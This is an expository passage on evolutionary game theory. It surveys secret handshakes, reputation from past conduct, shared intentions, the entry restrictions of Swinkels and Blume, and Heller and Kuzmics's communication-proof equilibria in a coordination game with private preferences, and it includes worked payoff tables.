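For outcomes in which everyone takes the same action, both results still hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible, with one exception. An inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when preferences are hidden may become unstable if there is any chance of seeing them. This depends on what happens when only one of two entrants recognises the other. Suppose each player independently sees the other's preferences with probability p, and entrants depart from the incumbents' action only when they see another entrant.

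- In the GOOD/BAD game, one-sided recognition produces a mismatch, and both entrants get nothing. Two entrants average 2p² + (1 − p)², which exceeds 1 only if p is above 2/3.
- In the dilemma, one-sided recognition gives one entrant 5 and the other 0, which averages 2.5 and is still better than mutual defection. Two entrants average 1 + 3p − p², which exceeds 1 for every positive p.

A small chance of recognition can therefore upset universal defection, but it can't protect cooperation. A defector in a population of cooperators gets 5 when unrecognised and at most 1 when recognised and punished. If recognition always leads to punishment, the defector averages 5 − 4p, which is more than the cooperators' 3 whenever p is below one half.

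The exception requires a signal that is completely reliable when it arrives. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that all strict equilibria are stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. Rare entrants gain little from such a signal because most of the players it flags are incumbents. If entrants are 1 per cent of the population, and the signal flags 55 per cent of entrants and 45 per cent of incumbents, only about 1.2 per cent of flagged players are entrants.

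### Past conduct

People often know something about how a stranger has treated others. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin model players who meet at random for a prisoner's dilemma, each seeing a small random sample of the partner's past actions. A few players follow fixed strategies regardless of their payoffs. They matter because some earlier models sustained cooperation by letting one defection set off a chain of others, so a few permanent defectors would end cooperation in those models.

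Universal defection is stable in this model no matter how many past actions players see. The 2015 version of *Observations on Cooperation* explains why a handshake fails. Entrants who defect against incumbents, as Robson's do, build up the same records as incumbents and so can't identify each other. Entrants who sometimes cooperate would build up distinctive records, but they would lose payoff in doing so because nearly everyone they meet defects.

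Whether cooperation can also be stable depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or a defector. Heller and Mohlin scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 1 + g and the other player gets −l. Defecting therefore gains g against a cooperator and l against a defector.

If g is larger than l, universal defection is the only equilibrium that withstands a small number of committed players. Players then gain most from defecting against people who are likely to cooperate, so they are more likely to defect against someone with a good record. Someone who always defects would therefore receive more cooperation than anyone else and outperform everyone who ever cooperates.

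If g is smaller than l, players who see at least two of a partner's past actions can sustain cooperation. They cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some cooperate and some defect, in proportions that make the immediate gain from defecting equal to the later loss from a worse record. When players see only one action, cooperation also requires g to be no more than 1, because some players still cooperate after seeing a defection, and a permanent defector earns 1 + g from each of them.

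Players might see other things about a partner's past meetings. The table applies Heller and Mohlin's conditions to two dilemmas, assuming players see at least two meetings. It lists the payoffs for defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone, in that order.

| What players see of each past meeting | Condition for cooperation | 5, 3, 1, 0 (g = 1, l = 1/2) | 4, 3, 1, −1 (g = 1/2, l = 1) |
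|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's action | g < l | No | Yes |
| Only whether both cooperated | g < (l + 1)/2 | No | Yes |
| Both players' actions | g < (l + 1)/2 | No | Yes |
| The partner's action, but only if the other player cooperated | None | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, victims and culprits have the same record. If g exceeds (l + 1)/2, others have to punish a bad meeting more than half the time to deter defection. But each bad meeting goes on two players' records, so it leads on average to more than one further bad meeting, and defection spreads. The information in the last row sustains cooperation in every dilemma because players can defect against a likely defector without damaging their own records. Seeing less can therefore help, since full information about both players' actions does not sustain cooperation in the first dilemma.

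A record of past conduct can protect cooperation from imitators, because nobody can acquire a good record without cooperating. But it gives a few cooperators no way to find each other in a population of defectors. A new message can start cooperation in such a population, though it can't keep imitators from exploiting it.

### Acting together

In models with visible preferences, entrants can have different preferences from incumbents. Newton (2017), in *Shared intentions*, keeps preferences fixed and lets the ability to act jointly evolve. People with this ability, whom we can call collaborators, can change their actions together when all of them would gain, while everyone else can only change alone.

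In an all-BAD population, two collaborators who meet switch to GOOD together, while every other pair plays BAD, so collaborators gain exactly as Robson's entrants do. In a 2015 draft of the article, Newton proves that collaborators take over the population whenever a joint improvement needs everyone in the group. Collaborators can also divide roles, such as chasing prey and lying in ambush, which is harder for entrants who only recognise one another and all follow the same rule.

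Free riders limit the spread of collaborators when a group needs only some of its members. Suppose three people can catch prey if any two of them hunt, the catch is worth 2 to each person, and hunting costs each hunter 1. Two collaborators will hunt, and a third person who can't collaborate eats without hunting. In Newton's model, collaborators' share of the population settles at 75 per cent. If hunting costs 1.8 instead, it settles at 25 per cent. It never falls to zero, because rare collaborators are far more likely than other people to be in a group where collaboration happens.

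Collaboration can also make a whole population worse off. Newton considers groups of three in which any two members can rob the third, gaining 1 each while the victim loses 3. When groups form at random, collaborators spread from any initial share. Once everyone is a collaborator, each group still has two robbers and a victim, so the average payoff is −1/3, compared with 0 if nobody robbed. Entrants who recognise each other pursue their own joint gain, which leads to efficiency only if it does not come at someone else's expense.

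Angus and Newton (2015) found another limit in a model of hunter-gatherers who coordinate on new technologies or norms. Collaboration spread rapidly when the benefits of adopting these were high, but it did not evolve when the benefits were low, even though they were positive. Newton attributes the pressure against collaboration to small groups that settle on joint choices and so slow the population's progress towards better practices.

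Newton's collaborators act together only with others who have the same ability, so the model assumes recognition. *Shared Intentions* (Rusch 2017) drops this assumption. Pairs play a random mixture of two-action games, and collaborators treat every partner as a fellow collaborator. Their main rivals are cautious players, who choose the action that avoids the worst possible payoff. When all twelve kinds of game in the model are equally common, collaborators do better than cautious players only if they make up more than two ninths of a population consisting of the two types. They must make up more than five sixths when 40 per cent of games are prisoner's dilemmas and each of the four other games in which the two types behave differently makes up 10 per cent. If prisoner's dilemmas exceed 45 per cent while those four shares stay the same, cautious players can invade a population of collaborators.

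### Entrants who must be in equilibrium

Newton assumes that collaborators consider the immediate effect of a joint change but not what anyone might do next, and defends this by arguing that the model describes early humans, "not bands of game theorists roving across the savannah". Two collaborators in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma therefore agree to cooperate and keep to the agreement, although either could gain by defecting. Collaborators take over a population of defectors because the model has no type that joins the agreement and then breaks it. Adding that type would bring back the imitation cycle.

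A different approach is to restrict who can enter. Swinkels (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability with Equilibrium Entrants*, observes that a strategy that upsets an ESS may itself be very unstable. Swinkels therefore admits only entrants whose strategy is a best reply to the population after they have joined it. These entrants must take each other's behaviour into account but need not foresee later entrants.

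Many handshakes pass this test. The table compares handshakers who make up 1 per cent of the population with a single person who gives the handshakers' signal and then plays the incumbents' action with everyone. The repeated dilemma is the earlier one with ten rounds on average, and handshakers play tit for tat with each other in it.

| Game | Handshaker earns | Signaller who plays the incumbents' action earns | Does Swinkels admit handshakers? |
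|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD/BAD | 1.01 | 0.99 | Yes |
| One-shot dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 1.02 | 1.04 | No |
| Repeated dilemma (3, 2, 1, 0) | 10.10 | 10.02 | Yes |

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, handshakers get higher payoffs than the incumbents, which is all that Robson requires, but cooperating with each other is not a best reply. A better signal wouldn't make it one, because defection gives a higher payoff whatever the players have said to each other. Any entrant who satisfies Swinkels's condition must therefore defect in every meeting, so universal defection survives.

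Swinkels's condition also blocks the drift that Kim and Sobel allow in the prisoner's dilemma, in which players come to answer an unused message with cooperation. Once a few such entrants are present, a player who sent that message and defected would earn more than they do. The entrants' strategy is therefore not a best reply, so the condition excludes them.

Blume (1996), in *Information Transmission and Preference Similarity*, defends a similar restriction for games in which an informed player sends messages to an uninformed one. A new strategy must be a best reply to the existing population, so that players lose nothing by switching early, and must also be an equilibrium, so that they have no regrets if everyone else follows. The secret handshake in the prisoner's dilemma meets the first requirement but not the second. Blume assumes that "players know an equilibrium when they see it",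 and accepts that no explicit process based on simple behaviour yet justifies the restriction.

That assumption suits people weighing a proposed change better than it suits blind mutation. Mutant handshakers can spread in the dilemma whether or not they are playing a best reply, and the population may then cooperate for a while. Swinkels's condition excludes these invaders, so it can miss changes that a less sophisticated population would go through. Players with private preferences face a similar requirement, because a handshake among them must be an equilibrium.

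The restriction matters less when the players' interests coincide. Schlag reports that Kim and Sobel used Swinkels's approach in a 1991 version of their paper and still found that the efficient outcomes were the only stable set in common interest games with two populations, provided the games' equilibria met a further condition.

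## Handshakes before or after players learn their types

In the GOOD/BAD game, everyone agrees which equilibrium is better. When preferences are private, a new convention can help some types and harm others, so "better" needs a definition. Yuval Heller and Christoph Kuzmics propose one in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied the secret handshake to games with private types before.

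### A coordination game with private preferences

Their game generalizes the one with two pedestrians. Players choose L or R, and each player's type is now a number between 0 and 1. If both play L, a player of type u gets 1 − u. If both play R, she gets u. If their choices differ, both get nothing.

| | Type v plays L | Type v plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Type u plays L** | 1 − u, 1 − v | 0, 0 |
| **Type u plays R** | 0, 0 | u, v |

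Types below 1/2 prefer L, types above 1/2 prefer R, and players further from 1/2 have stronger preferences. Type 0.9 gets 0.9 from matching on R and 0.1 from matching on L, while type 0.6 gets 0.6 and 0.4. All players except the two most extreme types would rather match on the side they like less than not match.

Heller and Kuzmics also apply the game to two firms that want to divide a market. L and R are the two ways to give each firm its own region, and a firm's type is how profitable one region is for it relative to the other. If the firms fail to coordinate, both sell in the same region and profits are low.

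Players exchange cheap-talk messages after they learn their types. A player's interim payoff is her average payoff over the types she might meet, once she knows her own type. Her ex ante payoff is the average of her interim payoffs over the types she might have.

Suppose that types are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that incumbents play R whatever anyone says. Type u has an interim payoff of u, so the ex ante payoff is 1/2. This is an equilibrium because anyone who played L would never match. But in a quarter of all meetings, both players prefer L and still play R.

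### Two ways to extend Robson's test

Entrants to this population can play R with incumbents and send each other messages that incumbents don't use. Two such messages are enough, one for "I prefer L" and one for "I prefer R". If two entrants prefer the same side, they play it. If they disagree, they need a fallback, which could be either L or R.

Either fallback gives entrants a reason to be honest with each other. Under fallback R, an entrant who prefers L and says so gets L half the time and R half the time, for an average payoff of 1/2, whatever her exact type. If she claimed to prefer R, she would always get R, which is worth less than 1/2 to her. An entrant who prefers R gets it every time by saying so. The same argument holds under fallback L, with L and R swapped.

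| Type | Incumbents always play R | Entrants with fallback L | Entrants with fallback R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Average over all types** | **1/2** | **5/8** | **5/8** |

The entrants' columns show what they earn from each other. Under either fallback, the half of the types it favours average 3/4 and the other half get 1/2, so the overall average is 5/8.

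A handshake passes the ex ante test if entrants average a higher payoff among themselves than incumbents get. Both fallbacks pass. Entrants who make up a share e of the population average 1/2 + e/8, which is more than 1/2 however few they are.

A handshake passes the interim test if no type loses by it and some types gain. Under fallback L, the payoff of every type above 1/2 drops from u to 1/2, so the handshake fails. Under fallback R, types above 1/2 still get u and types below 1/2 get 1/2 instead of u, so the handshake passes.

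Any handshake that passes the interim test also passes the ex ante test, because an average must rise if some of its parts rise and none fall. The interim test therefore allows fewer handshakes, so more incumbent populations survive under it.

The ex ante and interim tests differ most when one side cares more than the other. Suppose half the population has type 0.1 and half has type 0.6. When two players disagree, playing L gives the pair 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, while playing R gives them 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The average payoff across the population is 0.70 with fallback L and 0.55 with fallback R. If incumbents use fallback R, a handshake that moves to fallback L passes the ex ante test. It fails the interim test because the expected payoff of type 0.6 would drop from 0.6 to 0.5. The number of people on each side does not affect which fallback has the higher average, since every disagreement involves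 one person from each side.

Heller and Kuzmics point out that if players could renegotiate before learning their types as well as afterwards, only the fallback with the higher average payoff would remain. Both would remain if their averages tied, as they do with uniform types.

### Who would use the handshake

Heller and Kuzmics prefer the interim test because in many applications, people can use a handshake only once they know their types. A pedestrian, for example, already knows which way she will turn after the encounter. Under fallback L, a pedestrian of type 0.9 would have to give a signal that lowers her payoff because the handshake would have raised her expected payoff before she knew her type. They think it unlikely that she would agree to this. *The (Non)-Existence of Stable Mechanisms in Incomplete Information Environments* (2015) takes a similar approach to matching men with women.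 In its interim version, a group can replace the existing matching procedure only if all its members agree that they prefer the alternative.

In an evolutionary model, though, nobody has to agree to anything. Suppose people inherit a whole rule, which specifies what to do for every type, and draw a new type at each meeting. A pedestrian, for example, may be going somewhere different every day. Over 100 meetings with each other, entrants who use fallback L earn 62.5 on average, compared with 50 for incumbents. They lose when they want to go right but gain more when they want to go left. Selection acts on the total payoff, which favours the ex ante test. This conclusion and the calculations in the rest of this subsection are inferences from how selection works, not results from Heller and Kuzmics.

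Even in these conditions, fallback L is vulnerable to people who use the signal selectively. Suppose some people give it only when they prefer L and otherwise behave like incumbents. Anyone who doesn't give the signal gets R from everybody, so these selective signallers always get their preferred side from entrants who use fallback L. The table shows average payoffs.

| | Meets an incumbent | Meets an entrant with fallback L | Meets a selective signaller |
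|---|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent earns** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Entrant with fallback L earns** | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1/2 |
| **Selective signaller earns** | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/8 |

Selective signallers earn more than the other two groups in every mixture of the three, so they take over. When two of them meet, they play L if both prefer it and R otherwise, as under fallback R. In this example, selection on average payoffs therefore leads to the handshake that passes the interim test.

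Fallback L can last if players have no way to withhold the signal. Someone with a permanent mark, like a green beard, can't hide it when she wants to go right. Fallback L can also last if the incumbents disappear before any selective signallers arrive. Then nobody sends the old message, so the response to it can drift from R to L. Once that happens, withholding the signal no longer has an advantage.

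Now suppose that each person keeps the same type for life and learns only from others of that type. Let 1 per cent of every type try the handshake with fallback L. Entrants of type 0.1 earn 0.108, compared with 0.100 for incumbents of that type, so the handshake spreads among them. Entrants of type 0.9 earn 0.896, compared with 0.900 for incumbents, so they give it up. The handshake also spreads among the other types below 1/2 and disappears among those above it. In the end only people who prefer L give the signal, and the outcome is again the same as with fallback R. The gains of type 0.1 do not preserve the handshake among people of type 0.9, because the two groups never copy each other.

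### Evolution when types are fixed

*Evolution in Bayesian Games I* (Ely and Sandholm, 2004) supports this type-by-type account when preferences are fixed. Ely and Sandholm note that nearly all evolutionary game theory had assumed complete information. They study a large population in which people's preferences differ. Each group with the same preferences gradually moves towards its best reply to the behaviour of the whole population. The population is at rest exactly when it is in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

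Ely and Sandholm also show that the path of aggregate behaviour can be worked out without tracking each group separately. In Heller and Kuzmics's game without messages, let x be the share of the population that plays L. Type u expects (1 − u)x from L and u(1 − x) from R, so L is the better choice exactly when u is below x. If F(x) is the share of people whose types are below x, then x changes at the rate

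F(x) − x.

With uniform types, F(x) equals x and the rate is always zero. If 10 per cent of people come to play L, players with types below 0.1 will want to keep playing it, and nothing pushes the population back to always playing R. The uniform example is therefore a borderline case. With fewer extreme types, all-R is properly stable. For example, if F(x) is 2x² for x up to 1/2, the share playing L shrinks whenever it starts below 1/2.

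A population with many extreme types behaves differently. Suppose three quarters of people have types below 1/4 or above 3/4, divided equally between the two ranges and spread evenly within them, and the other quarter are spread evenly in between. If 1 per cent of people play L, L is the best choice for 1.5 per cent, so its share grows until it reaches half the population. Everyone then plays their preferred side, and half of all meetings end in a mismatch. The average payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.41, although everyone who switched gained by it at the time.

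Heller and Kuzmics give a general condition for an equilibrium without communication to withstand small disturbances. The density of types at the cutoff between L and R must be less than 1, the density of the uniform distribution. They adapt this condition from Sandholm's *Evolution in Bayesian games II* (2007), which gives simple conditions for the stability and instability of purified equilibria under the same process. In a purified equilibrium, private differences in payoffs lead each type to a definite action, but the choice looks random to other players.

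These results do not settle which handshake test is right. When one person changes her strategy alone, the ex ante and interim views agree, because she can choose the best action for each of her possible types separately. They can disagree when a group changes together, because each type's payoff then depends on what the other types have adopted. Ely and Sandholm consider only individual adjustment. They also assume that almost everyone has a single best reply. This assumption fails with cheap talk, because every type does equally well with any plan for answering an unused message. Applying their approach to handshakes is reasonable by analogy, but it does not follow from their theorems.

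### Efficiency at three stages

Economists distinguished ex ante from interim improvements before anyone applied the distinction to handshakes. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares concepts of efficiency for decision rules, which assign an outcome to every combination of types. A rule is efficient at a given stage if no alternative improves on it at that stage.

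- **Ex ante**, an alternative is an improvement if it raises someone's average payoff and lowers nobody's.
- **Interim**, it must be at least as good for every type of every person and better for some type.
- **Ex post**, when everyone's types are known, it must be at least as good for everyone in every combination of types and better for someone in at least one.

An improvement in every combination of types is also an improvement for each type on average, and therefore for each person on average. So fewer changes count as improvements at later stages. Three changes in the game with uniform types show the difference.

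| Current rule | Alternative | Ex ante | Interim | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always play R | Fallback L | Better | Not better | Not better |
| Types up to 0.3 play L, others play R | Toss a coin on disagreement | Better | Better | Not better |
| Always play R | Fallback R | Better | Better | Better |

In the middle row, players start from an equilibrium without communication. Under the alternative, they state their preferred sides, play the side they both prefer if they agree, and toss a fair coin if they don't. Heller and Kuzmics show that players can replace the coin by each adding a random 0 or 1 to her message and playing L when the two digits differ. Every type's average payoff rises, with type 0.9's, for example, going from 0.63 to 0.70. But when type 0.9 meets type 0.4, they always played R under the old rule and play it only half the time under the new one, which lowers type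 0.9's payoff from 0.9 to 0.5. The alternative still passes the interim test because a player doesn't know whom she will meet when she decides whether to join.

Holmstrom and Myerson have six concepts in all, because at each stage they also distinguish between assuming players are honest and requiring the rule to make honesty worthwhile. Roger Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007), gives an example of how much this can matter. A seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $100 or $20, with each possibility equally likely. A mediator might ask for their values and recommend a trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's value is higher. An honest seller with a value of $0 would expect a profit of $30, but could expect $45 by claiming that the object was worth $80.

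The mediator can give traders a reason to be honest by blocking some trades. The $0 seller and the $100 buyer are the eager types. Two eager traders trade at $50. If only one is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager one $20 and the other no gain. Eager traders then expect $33.33 whether they are honest or not. A worthwhile trade fails to happen one time in twelve, and letting it go ahead could then make both traders better off. But if the mediator always allowed it, an eager trader would expect $40 from lying and only $35 from honesty, so the plan would fail. Myerson describes the plan as incentive-efficient ex ante because no plan that gives people a reason to be honest can do better.

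Čopič (2017) writes in *Robust Efficient Decision Rules* that Holmstrom and Myerson set aside the ex post version of incentive efficiency. They argued that once all information is public, nobody has anything to lie about, so ordinary Pareto efficiency is the appropriate standard. Čopič replies that a rule people would not follow honestly is not a real alternative at any stage.

Honesty is easier to obtain in the coordination game. In Myerson's plan, an eager seller who learned that the buyer was eager would lie, because claiming to value the object at $80 would then bring $66.67 instead of $50. In the coordination game, with either fallback rule, a player has no reason to lie even if she hears the other's message first. Under fallback R, if the other player says "R", the outcome is R whatever she says, and if the other player says "L", she gets the outcome she prefers by stating her true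 preference. Heller and Kuzmics prove more generally that, given either fallback, no way of choosing messages ever does better than stating one's preferred side.

### Rules that informed players would keep

People may abandon a rule even if it is efficient. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone votes to reject an incentive-efficient rule. This can happen because interim efficiency takes account of every type each person might have been, but each person votes only as their actual type. They call a rule durable if it can withstand such unanimous rejection, and prove that efficient durable rules exist.

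What players can infer from a vote also matters. In the coordination game, suppose that fallback L is the convention and two players who both prefer R vote on replacing it with fallback R. Before either has sent a message, each expects 1/2 from fallback L and u from fallback R, so both vote for the change. But they gain nothing from it, because fallback L would have led them to R anyway. If only players who prefer R vote for the change, the two can infer from the unanimous vote that they both prefer R.

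Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studies how much it matters whether people agree on a rule before or after they learn their private information. If they can agree beforehand, there are good reasons to expect an incentive-efficient outcome. If they bargain afterwards, the bargaining can leak information, which may restrict what they can achieve. But Crawford finds at least one bargaining procedure that lets informed people reach the same incentive-efficient outcomes as people who committed beforehand, so the result depends on the procedure as well as the timing.

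Another result of Holmstrom and Myerson's helps explain why the interim test must include every type. *Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information* explains that we need only look for improvements within events that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of them, knows that the others know, and so on. Before anyone speaks in Heller and Kuzmics's game, it is common knowledge only that each player could be of any type, so a change that both players know to be an improvement for both must suit every type. Once they have honestly stated their preferred sides, it is common knowledge which half of the range each player's type lies in, and a new proposal has to suit only the types that would have sent those messages.

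## Communication-proof equilibria as the interim test

A handshake passes the interim test if it makes no type worse off and some types better off. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values (Extended Version)*, Heller and Kuzmics (2020) call an equilibrium communication-proof if it withstands every such handshake, because the players would not move to another equilibrium even if they could talk again.

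### One informed player

The concept comes from Blume and Sobel's *Communication-proof equilibria in cheap-talk games* (1995), which studies games between a sender who has private information and a receiver who must act without it. Suppose a guide knows which of two roads is open, and a driver who thinks each is equally likely to be open has to choose one. Both get 1 if the driver takes the open road and 0 otherwise. In a babbling equilibrium, the driver ignores the guide and always takes the north road, which is open half the time.

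If the guide gets another chance to speak, he can say which road is open, and if the driver believes him, both get 1 for certain. Compared with babbling, the guide does equally well when the north road is open and better when the south road is, and the driver's expected payoff doubles. Babbling therefore does not survive further talk, but honest advice does, because nobody can get more than 1.

In other games the proposed replacement may itself be open to replacement, so it is less clear which proposals to take seriously. Blume and Sobel divide a game's equilibria into good and bad ones, so that no good equilibrium can destabilise another good one. The good ones are the communication-proof equilibria. They prove that these equilibria exist and that, in a class of common interest games, they lead to efficient outcomes.

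Economists apply similar tests to contracts and long-term relationships. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players might threaten to defect forever after a single defection. But once somebody has defected, both would gain from forgiving it and starting again, so if they could talk, they would agree not to carry out the threat.

Several earlier refinements of cheap-talk equilibrium test whether a surprise announcement by the sender would be believable, assuming that no further messages follow. Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, point out that these refinements no longer apply if the receiver has not committed to listen to only one message. Blume (1996) had already looked for sets of equilibria that withstand replacement by other equilibria. When the sender's and receiver's interests partly coincide, these sets contain only equilibria in which messages convey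 some information, which excludes babbling.

### Two informed players

In the coordination game with private preferences, each player knows their own type and sends a message before choosing L or R. A strategy specifies which message each type sends, possibly at random, and a cutoff for every pair of messages. Types up to the cutoff play L and types above it play R. Considering only cutoffs loses no generality, because lower types always have more to gain from L.

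Messages change what the players believe about each other. If f(u) is the density of type u in the population, s(u) is the probability that type u sends a certain message, and S is the probability that a random player sends it, then the density of type u among senders of the message is

f(u)s(u)/S.

Suppose, for example, that types are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that players say how strongly they feel.

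| Message | Sent by types |
|---|---|
| Strong left | Below 1/3 |
| Mild left | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Mild right | 1/2 to 2/3 |
| Strong right | Above 2/3 |

Two players who name the same side play it. If they name different sides and only one feels strongly, they play that player's side. Two mild players who disagree toss a coin. Two strong players who disagree have no agreed rule. Types below 1/4 insist on L and types above 3/4 insist on R, while those between 1/4 and 1/3 or between 2/3 and 3/4 give way. Each strong player therefore insists with probability 3/4. They match only if exactly one gives way, so they mismatch with probability 5/8.

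This is an equilibrium. Type 0.4 could get her way more often by claiming to feel strongly, but she would also get into clashes, and her expected payoff would fall from about 0.52 to 0.50. The players reveal something about the strength of their preferences, but some of them fail to coordinate as a result.

Suppose two players who have just heard "strong left" and "strong right" can each send one more message before they act. Each knows that the other's type is in the most extreme third on the opposite side. If they go ahead as planned, no type on either side has an expected payoff above 1/4, whereas every type's expected payoff is 1/2 if they toss a coin instead.

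Heller and Kuzmics say that, once messages have been sent, a new equilibrium trumps the planned behaviour if it gives every type that could have sent its player's message at least the same payoff, and some type a higher one. Types that would have sent different messages don't count, because both players know that they are absent. The new behaviour must also be an equilibrium given the players' current beliefs, so they cannot agree on a plan that one of them would want to break.

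In population terms, the extra messages are the secret handshake.

Heller and Kuzmics use two definitions of what it means to survive this test:

- An equilibrium is **strongly communication-proof** if nothing trumps it after any pair of messages that the players send.
- An equilibrium is **weakly communication-proof** if no strongly communication-proof equilibrium trumps it.

Blume and Sobel's concept lies between the two. The three can differ in a game with only four equilibria, A, B, C and D, where the only trumping relations are that B trumps A, C trumps B, and D trumps C. Such a chain is possible because each comparison includes only the types that remain after certain messages, so C may improve on B without improving on A.

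| Equilibrium | Trumped by | Strongly communication-proof | Good in Blume and Sobel's sense | Weakly communication-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | No | No | Yes |
| B | C | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | D | No | No | No |
| D | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

D is good because nothing trumps it, and C is bad because D trumps it. B is good because only a bad equilibrium trumps it, and A is bad because B trumps it. The strong definition rejects B because of a proposal that would not last, while the weak definition accepts A because B is not completely secure. These differences do not matter in the coordination game.

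### The three properties

The main theorem of *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* is that a strategy is a communication-proof equilibrium, in either the strong or the weak sense, if and only if it has three properties:

1. The players never mismatch. After any pair of messages that they send, both play L or both play R.
2. If both prefer the same action, they play it.
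3. They reveal only which action they prefer. Every message sent by players who prefer L gives its sender the same chance of ending up at L, and no other message gives a higher chance. The same is true of R for players who prefer R.

Under the third property, claiming a strong preference works no better than claiming a mild one. Types 0.1 and 0.4 have the same chance of getting L, although they differ a good deal in how much they care.

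Because the strong and weak definitions select the same equilibria here, any definition between them does too. This makes the result more credible, since it doesn't depend on whether players should ignore unstable proposals or consider every proposal.

The theorem assumes that players have at least four messages to choose from, which is enough for one further round of talk to settle any disagreement. The results are the same with two messages if players get two further rounds or can both observe a random event. They also hold if the original conversation has many rounds or the two players' types come from different distributions. With more than two players, they hold if everyone has to choose the same action for anyone to earn something.

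### Left tendency

The three properties leave open only what happens when one player prefers L and the other prefers R. The left tendency of an equilibrium is the probability that two such players end up playing L. It is 1 under fallback L and 0 under fallback R.

Suppose a share q of the population prefers L, and call the left tendency t. A player who prefers L ends up at L whenever her partner prefers it too, and in a share t of the other cases. Her total chance of L is therefore

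q + (1 − q)t.

A player who prefers R ends up at L only when her partner prefers L and the disagreement is settled in favor of L, which happens with probability qt. Otherwise they play R. In two surviving equilibria with the same left tendency, players may use different words, and use them in more or less complicated ways, but every type has the same expected payoff in both.

Left tendencies between 0 and 1 require randomness, which players can create with their messages. In the coin flip, each message includes a random 0 or 1, and players who disagree play L if their digits differ. Neither player can change the odds by choosing her digit, because the other player's digit will differ from it half the time whichever she picks.

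With more digits, players can produce other probabilities. If each player also sends a number from 0 to 3 and they play R only when the two numbers sum to a multiple of four, the left tendency is 3/4. The table gives each type's expected payoff when types are uniformly distributed.

| Rule when players disagree | Messages used | Left tendency | Type 0.1 | Type 0.4 | Type 0.6 | Type 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
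| Fallback R | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Coin flip | 4 | 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Numbers from 0 to 3 | 8 | 3/4 | 0.80 | 0.575 | 0.525 | 0.60 |
| Fallback L | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each move down the table benefits every type below 1/2 and hurts every type above 1/2. All types would therefore never agree to replace one rule in the table with another, which is why so many of the rules survive together. The surviving equilibria all have the same outcome when two players want the same thing, and in all of them players who disagree still coordinate. Without the test, a Bayesian Nash equilibrium can involve babbling, frequent mismatches, or claims about how strongly players feel.

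### Why other equilibria fail

The proof that a surviving equilibrium must have the three properties takes them in order.

#### No mismatches

Suppose that the players may still mismatch after some pair of messages. As in the game without messages, each player's cutoff equals the probability that her partner plays L. Some new rule always improves on such an equilibrium, but which rule does so depends on where the two cutoffs lie.

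| The players' cutoffs | Rule that trumps the planned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Neither is above 1/2 | Fallback R |
| Neither is below 1/2 | Fallback L |
| One is below 1/2 and the other above | Coin flip |

In the first row, everyone who prefers R already plays it, and under fallback R their partner always plays it too. Players who prefer L now coordinate on L whenever their partner also prefers it, and otherwise they at least match on R. For example, if types are uniform and both players have a cutoff of 0.3, moving to fallback R raises the payoff of type 0.1 from 0.27 to 0.50 and that of type 0.9 from 0.63 to 0.90. The same argument applies to the second row with L and R swapped.

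The coin flip would not always work in the first row. If both cutoffs were 0.1, type 0.9 would already get 0.81, and the coin flip would give her only 0.70. But it works in the third row, where one player is more likely than not to play L and the other is more likely than not to play R. The clash between strong left and strong right, with cutoffs of 1/4 and 3/4, is an example.

When both cutoffs are exactly 1/2, all three rules are improvements. Suppose that types are uniform and that players follow their own taste without talking. Type u gets her preferred side half the time and nothing the other half, because half of all partners prefer the opposite side. Under the coin-flip rule, she still gets her preferred side when her partner shares her preference. When they disagree, she now gets L or R with equal probability, which is worth

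(1 − u)/2 + u/2 = 1/2,

whatever her type. Disagreements make up half of all meetings, so every type gains exactly 1/4. Type 0.1 goes from 0.45 to 0.70, and type 0.4 goes from 0.30 to 0.55.

The fallback rules also add 1/4 on average in this case, but less evenly. Fallback R adds u/2 to the payoff of type u, so type 0.9 gains 0.45 and type 0.1 gains only 0.05. Fallback L adds (1 − u)/2.

Following one's own taste can be stable when nobody can talk. In the population where three quarters of people had extreme types, individual adjustment led to this pattern and lowered the average payoff to about 0.41. Half of that population prefers each side, so the coin-flip rule would again add 1/4 to every type's payoff, raising the average to about 0.66.

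#### The jointly preferred action

Suppose next that players always match, but some pair of messages leads them to R even though both might prefer L. They can move to fallback R by asking each other once more which side they prefer. As in the population where everyone always plays R, nobody loses and some types gain, so fallback R trumps the old plan.

This step also shows that players who prefer different sides cannot send the same message. If they did, two senders who both prefer L would have to play L, and two who both prefer R would have to play R, but the players could not tell these cases apart from their messages.

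#### No information about strength

The last step does not need any new proposal. Once players always match, a message matters to its sender only through the chance b that it leads to L. Type u then expects

(1 − u)b + u(1 − b) = u + (1 − 2u)b.

If u is below 1/2, this rises with b, so every type that prefers L chooses a message with the highest available b. Types that prefer R choose one with the lowest. Type 0.1 gains more than type 0.4 from a higher b, but both rank the messages in the same order, so they have no reason to choose differently.

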